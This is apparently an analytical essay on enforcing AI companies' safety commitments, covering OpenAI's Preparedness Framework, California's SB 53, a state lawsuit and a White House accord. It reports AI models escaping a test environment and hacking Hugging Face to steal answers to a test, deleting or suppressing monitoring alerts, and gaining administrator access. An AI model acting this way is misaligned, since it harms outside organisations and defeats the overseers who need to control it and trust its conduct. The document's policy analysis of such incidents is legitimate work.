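Long-range autonomy is also hard to measure. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI published when it revised the framework in 2025, lists this ability among the "research categories" for which the company was still developing tests. In 2026 OpenAI still had no definitive test and relied on substitutes. This means it released the model without the safeguards when it could not measure well the ability that determined whether they were required. A commitment drafted on the Carnegie Endowment's advice would have required the safeguards as soon as the model came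 near the threshold.

The test results in OpenAI's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, support both sides. In simulated attacks on computer networks, the model succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. In one scenario, it set off alarms, found a key in a log and deleted the alerts. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But improvement does not prove that the model had crossed the threshold, and the model solved none of the challenges in the security firm Irregular's separate test of multi-stage attacks.

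Whether this case was a breach remains disputed. The release was public and the argument is mainly about the rule, so more monitoring would not settle it. In the Chinese case, by contrast, the rule was clear, but nobody could establish what had happened underground.

### How SB 53 turns a promise into a duty

A California law, SB 53, creates a legal way to settle such arguments. Since January 2026, it has required major AI companies to publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, defined as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A company must follow its own framework and may not mislead the public about whether it does.

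The law lets a company decide most of what its safety plan says, but once the company publishes the plan, it has a legal duty to follow it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the minimum as adopting a safety plan of one's choice, being honest about it, and changing it when necessary instead of violating it.

Unlike a watchdog group, a court can rule on what ambiguous wording means. The penalties matter less than the ruling. They can run into millions of dollars, but a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $5 million in about two hours. The ruling could cost much more if it led large customers or other regulators to stop accepting the company's assurances.

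After the Midas Project's charge, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. SB 53 also doesn't stop a company from weakening its framework before doing something the framework prohibits, so a company that finds a pledge inconvenient has a strong reason to revise it first.

### The attack on Hugging Face

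In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and another was unreleased.

The attack raised the possibility of a second breach. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of any model that reached the "Critical" level until it had specified suitable safeguards. A model can reach this level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Several safety experts thought the models seemed to qualify, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026).

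Johnston was one of them, but he also saw how OpenAI could disagree. Another part of the definition refers to finding unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it wasn't clear that the models had exploited the most severe kind. OpenAI did not say whether it considered the models Critical. It promised a technical report after an internal review.

The attack also weakened OpenAI's February defence. The models reportedly operated for days without human direction, and OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's own reading of the framework, a model with both characteristics needed the safeguards against misalignment. However, the attack does not show that the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex had the same autonomy.

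On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It also tightened its test environments and began preparing a new version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that the run remained on hold until 28 August.

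The pause was a correction and the new framework will be a revision. Neither required OpenAI to admit a breach. Together they are the clearest change of conduct in any of these cases. It is uncertain how much exposure contributed, because a company whose models escape and attack outsiders has good reason to improve its controls even if nobody finds out.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over its testing. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight, but that it ignored or missed signs over several weeks that its agents had escaped. These allegations are unproven. By OpenAI's own account, it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face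 reported the attack.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. He says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. In one attack, the agents allegedly gained administrator access to OpenAI's systems.

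The complaint's title cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, which changes what the state has to prove. To show a breach of the framework, the state would need to establish what OpenAI promised and that the company did something else, but it can argue that an assurance was deceptive even if its wording was too vague for anyone to identify a breach. "Strict control" would be a poor term in a voluntary commitment, but a court can still consider whether it gave customers who read it a false impression.

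Bonta wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, impose penalties and make the company give up profits from the practices he calls dangerous, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In a statement carried by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It added that it had made a transparent effort to understand the problem and would continue to work with Bonta's office.

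Other companies have the same problem, but that is no defense to the charge that OpenAI misled the public about its own controls. It does matter to what a court should order, because rules for one company would leave the same danger at the others. The latest report on the case, Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, was published about a week after the filing and mentions no ruling.

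Other states had already used similar laws over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). On 14 October eight more states each sued in their own courts. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis note in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (2026) that these states did not wait for federal rules on AI. The eight states allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design endangered children and other vulnerable people. These suits rest on the same idea that a public claim of safety can be deceptive, though they don't concern OpenAI's promises about its most dangerous models.

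### Which audiences reacted

State officials have reacted much more visibly than customers or investors:

| Audience | Known reaction | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Private plaintiffs filed five complaints against OpenAI in one week of October | Some users want compensation, but there is no sign of a general loss of business |
| Staff | Current and former OpenAI employees warned publicly about losing control of AI | They add to the pressure and may know about breaches that outsiders cannot see |
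| Investors | Continued to finance both companies | They expect little loss, or expect growth to outweigh it |
| Legislators | California made published frameworks binding; a US senator opened an inquiry into the July attack | They can give future promises legal force |
| Attorneys general and courts | Investigations, subpoenas and lawsuits, with no known judgment on the July attack | They can obtain evidence and order changes |
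| Competitors | Some matched safety pledges | They have seldom acted as public accusers |

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the private complaints. They are weak evidence that customers in general have lost trust, because a person can sue over an injury while millions of others keep using the product. In late September, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. OpenAI may not get that amount or valuation, but two months after the attack it evidently did not expect investors to desert it.

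A lawsuit adds a legal penalty to any reputational loss, which shows in how officials treat the company's next assurance. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Bonta cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 after it signed a binding agreement with security commitments. A year later he demanded documents and then sought a court order. Fifteen states also joined in demanding transparency after the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. For an AI company, losing the trust of officials who must approve its plans may be the most damaging loss of trust.

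### Would a competitor speak up?

Competitors seem well placed to expose a breach. They understand the technology, hire each other's former staff, and gain customers if a rival loses trust. But they may also have broken similar promises, and accusing a rival would draw scrutiny to their own records.

Suppose a company would gain 30 by exposing a competitor but lose 80 if the resulting scrutiny uncovered a similar breach of its own. If it thinks the chance of this is 50%, its expected loss is 40, which is more than the gain, so it stays silent. A company with a clean record that puts the chance at 10% expects to lose only 8 and will speak up. The best accuser is therefore a competitor that has kept its own promises and can prove it.

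The record fits the second view better. The Midas Project, a journalist and state officials brought the main charges against Anthropic and OpenAI. Hugging Face reported the July attack to OpenAI, but it was the victim and does not compete to build the most powerful models, although the Los Angeles Times calls it a rival. Anthropic did turn out to share the fault. Nine days after OpenAI announced the incident, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

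However, a competitor's public silence doesn't prove that it shares the guilt. It may expect others to make the charge, or may pass information to a journalist anonymously. It also knows that audiences will suspect its motives, as Terman's work on rivals would predict. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, sued OpenAI in 2024 for allegedly abandoning its non-profit mission, and OpenAI accused him of trying to slow a competitor. The lawsuit shows that competitors sometimes make accusations openly, but it concerned a different promise, and Musk had a personal history with OpenAI.

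A competitor can reduce suspicion of its motives by, for example, pointing to two public documents that contradict each other or giving its evidence to the attorney general. Hugging Face had records of the attack on its own systems.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, two months after the attack, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would appoint somebody to oversee it, but nobody can enforce it in court as an agreement.

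The terms mostly require a company to set up institutions, so it is easier to see whether they exist than whether they work:

| Term | A failure that outsiders might notice | A failure that could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| External auditor | The company names no auditor, or dismisses one after a dispute | The auditor sees too little or may not publish what it finds |
| Board committee | The company has no such committee | The committee approves whatever managers propose |
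| Internal controls | Models escape and harm another company | Staff remove controls during internal tests |

A company could meet all three terms and still have serious accidents. OpenAI already had a Safety and Security Committee in July, and its models still escaped. An escape would not by itself prove a breach of the accord, because controls can fail. To reveal a breach, the auditor would need to test the controls against a stated standard and publish whether the company met it. The separate pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI to admit outside evaluators could help if they have enough access.

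The accord may carry more legal risk than its drafters suggest. If a company told customers that it followed the accord and an investigation showed otherwise, an attorney general could argue that the claim was deceptive. The state would be enforcing its consumer law, not the accord, but the company would still face a penalty for a false claim about a voluntary promise.

### Whether companies will promise less

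The same risk gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. SB 53 could strengthen this incentive because more ambitious promises create larger legal duties under it.

In May 2026, less than four months after the Midas Project's charge, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including internal practices that go beyond the law. The separation might make legal compliance easier to follow. It might also help the company argue that promises outside the legal document are not binding. A company that can make that argument may be willing to leave more ambitious promises in its public documents, but their enforcement would again depend on reputation.

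Fear of legal trouble can't explain all of AI companies' secrecy. In April 2025, before SB 53 took effect, a critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the new text omitted incident reporting and that OpenAI had previously declined to share security incidents. Companies also want to protect trade secrets. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI sued California in December 2025 to block a law requiring AI companies to reveal their training data, which xAI said would destroy its trade secrets.

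According to the Associated Press, Bonta used OpenAI's own publications in his complaint, including a report that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts. Other companies may conclude that being candid after an incident provides evidence for a lawsuit.

Suppose a company loses 40 if it reports an incident itself and 100 if others expose it. It does better to report if the chance of exposure is above 40%. If officials use such reports in court and the loss from reporting rises to 70, the company will report only if the chance of exposure is above 70%. The attack on Hugging Face had a victim who knew about it, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. An escape that affects only the company's own computers is much easier to hide. Bonta's complaint that OpenAI withheld details of the full set of incidents fits this reasoning.

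So far, exposure has not stopped companies from making promises. OpenAI published technical and independent reports after the attack, and six companies signed the accord. But companies have more reason to sign broad promises than precise ones. A legislature could reduce this problem by setting the minimum content of a safety framework, so that a company could not escape liability by promising almost nothing. It could also lower penalties for incidents that a company reports promptly and in full.
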